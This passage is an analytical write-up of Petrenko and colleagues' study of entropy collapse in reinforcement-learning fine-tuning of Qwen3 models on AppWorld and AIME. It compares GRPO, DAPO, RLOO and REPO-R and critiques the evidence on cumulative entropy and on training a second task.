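Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's developers had already optimised it heavily for this kind of problem, mostly by making it more certain of solutions it could already find. On AppWorld, it had to discover new behaviour. That would explain why exploration helped on AppWorld but not on these problems. The length limit may have added to the difference, because a model that switches between approaches uses up its tokens quickly. They allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, to make the problems harder and force the model to reason compactly.

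Entropy did not collapse under any of the methods on the 32B model in this setting, and it rose even under GRPO. The AIME runs therefore show the harm from adding entropy when there was already enough, and they provide little evidence about the effects of collapse.

### Entropy over the whole run

Petrenko and colleagues add up a model's entropy at every training step until a given checkpoint. This total may be a better measure than the entropy at the end, because the model explores during training. A run that stays at 0.2 nats for 100 steps has a total of 20, while one that falls steadily from 0.2 to zero over the same period has a total of 10. They found that checkpoints with a higher total tended to have higher test accuracy, more clearly on AppWorld than on AIME. Runs whose entropy differed only in the last few steps performed about equally well.

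The idea makes sense, because a model can learn from exploration early on and not need it later. It would also explain why RLOO still did well despite losing a third of its entropy by its best checkpoint.

The correlation is flawed evidence, though, because entropy is never negative, so its total over training can only grow, and accuracy usually grows with training too. Two checkpoints from the same run would show the pattern even if exploration were useless. Comparing runs at the same training step avoids this problem. On AppWorld, the runs whose entropy collapsed early fell behind the others, which supports the argument, but the runs also used different algorithms, so something other than entropy could have caused the gap.

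### Learning a second task

Preserving entropy might matter most for what a model can learn next. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AIME, then trained the best checkpoint on AppWorld, and repeated the experiment with the tasks in the opposite order. In both orders, models trained with GRPO did much worse on the second task than those trained with DAPO or REPO-R, averaged over three seeds. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that the models whose entropy had collapsed had lost their ability to explore.

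If that is right, accuracy on the first task doesn't reflect all the harm done by entropy collapse. After the first task, the GRPO model scored 45% on AIME 2024, about the same as REPO-R (45%) and DAPO (43%), so those scores alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer one model. Developers often train a model on several tasks in turn, and for them the unmeasured harm could matter more than a point or two on the current benchmark.

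The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of starting from a collapsed model, because each method seems to have been used in both stages. GRPO also did worse than DAPO on AppWorld when it started from the original model, by 5 points on the standard test and 7 on the hard one, so some of its deficit in the second stage may come from the training method. GRPO's AIME checkpoint had also lost only 47% of its entropy, far from a complete collapse. Training the GRPO checkpoint further with REPO-R, and the REPO-R checkpoint with GRPO, would separate the effect of the starting model from the effect of the second-stage method.
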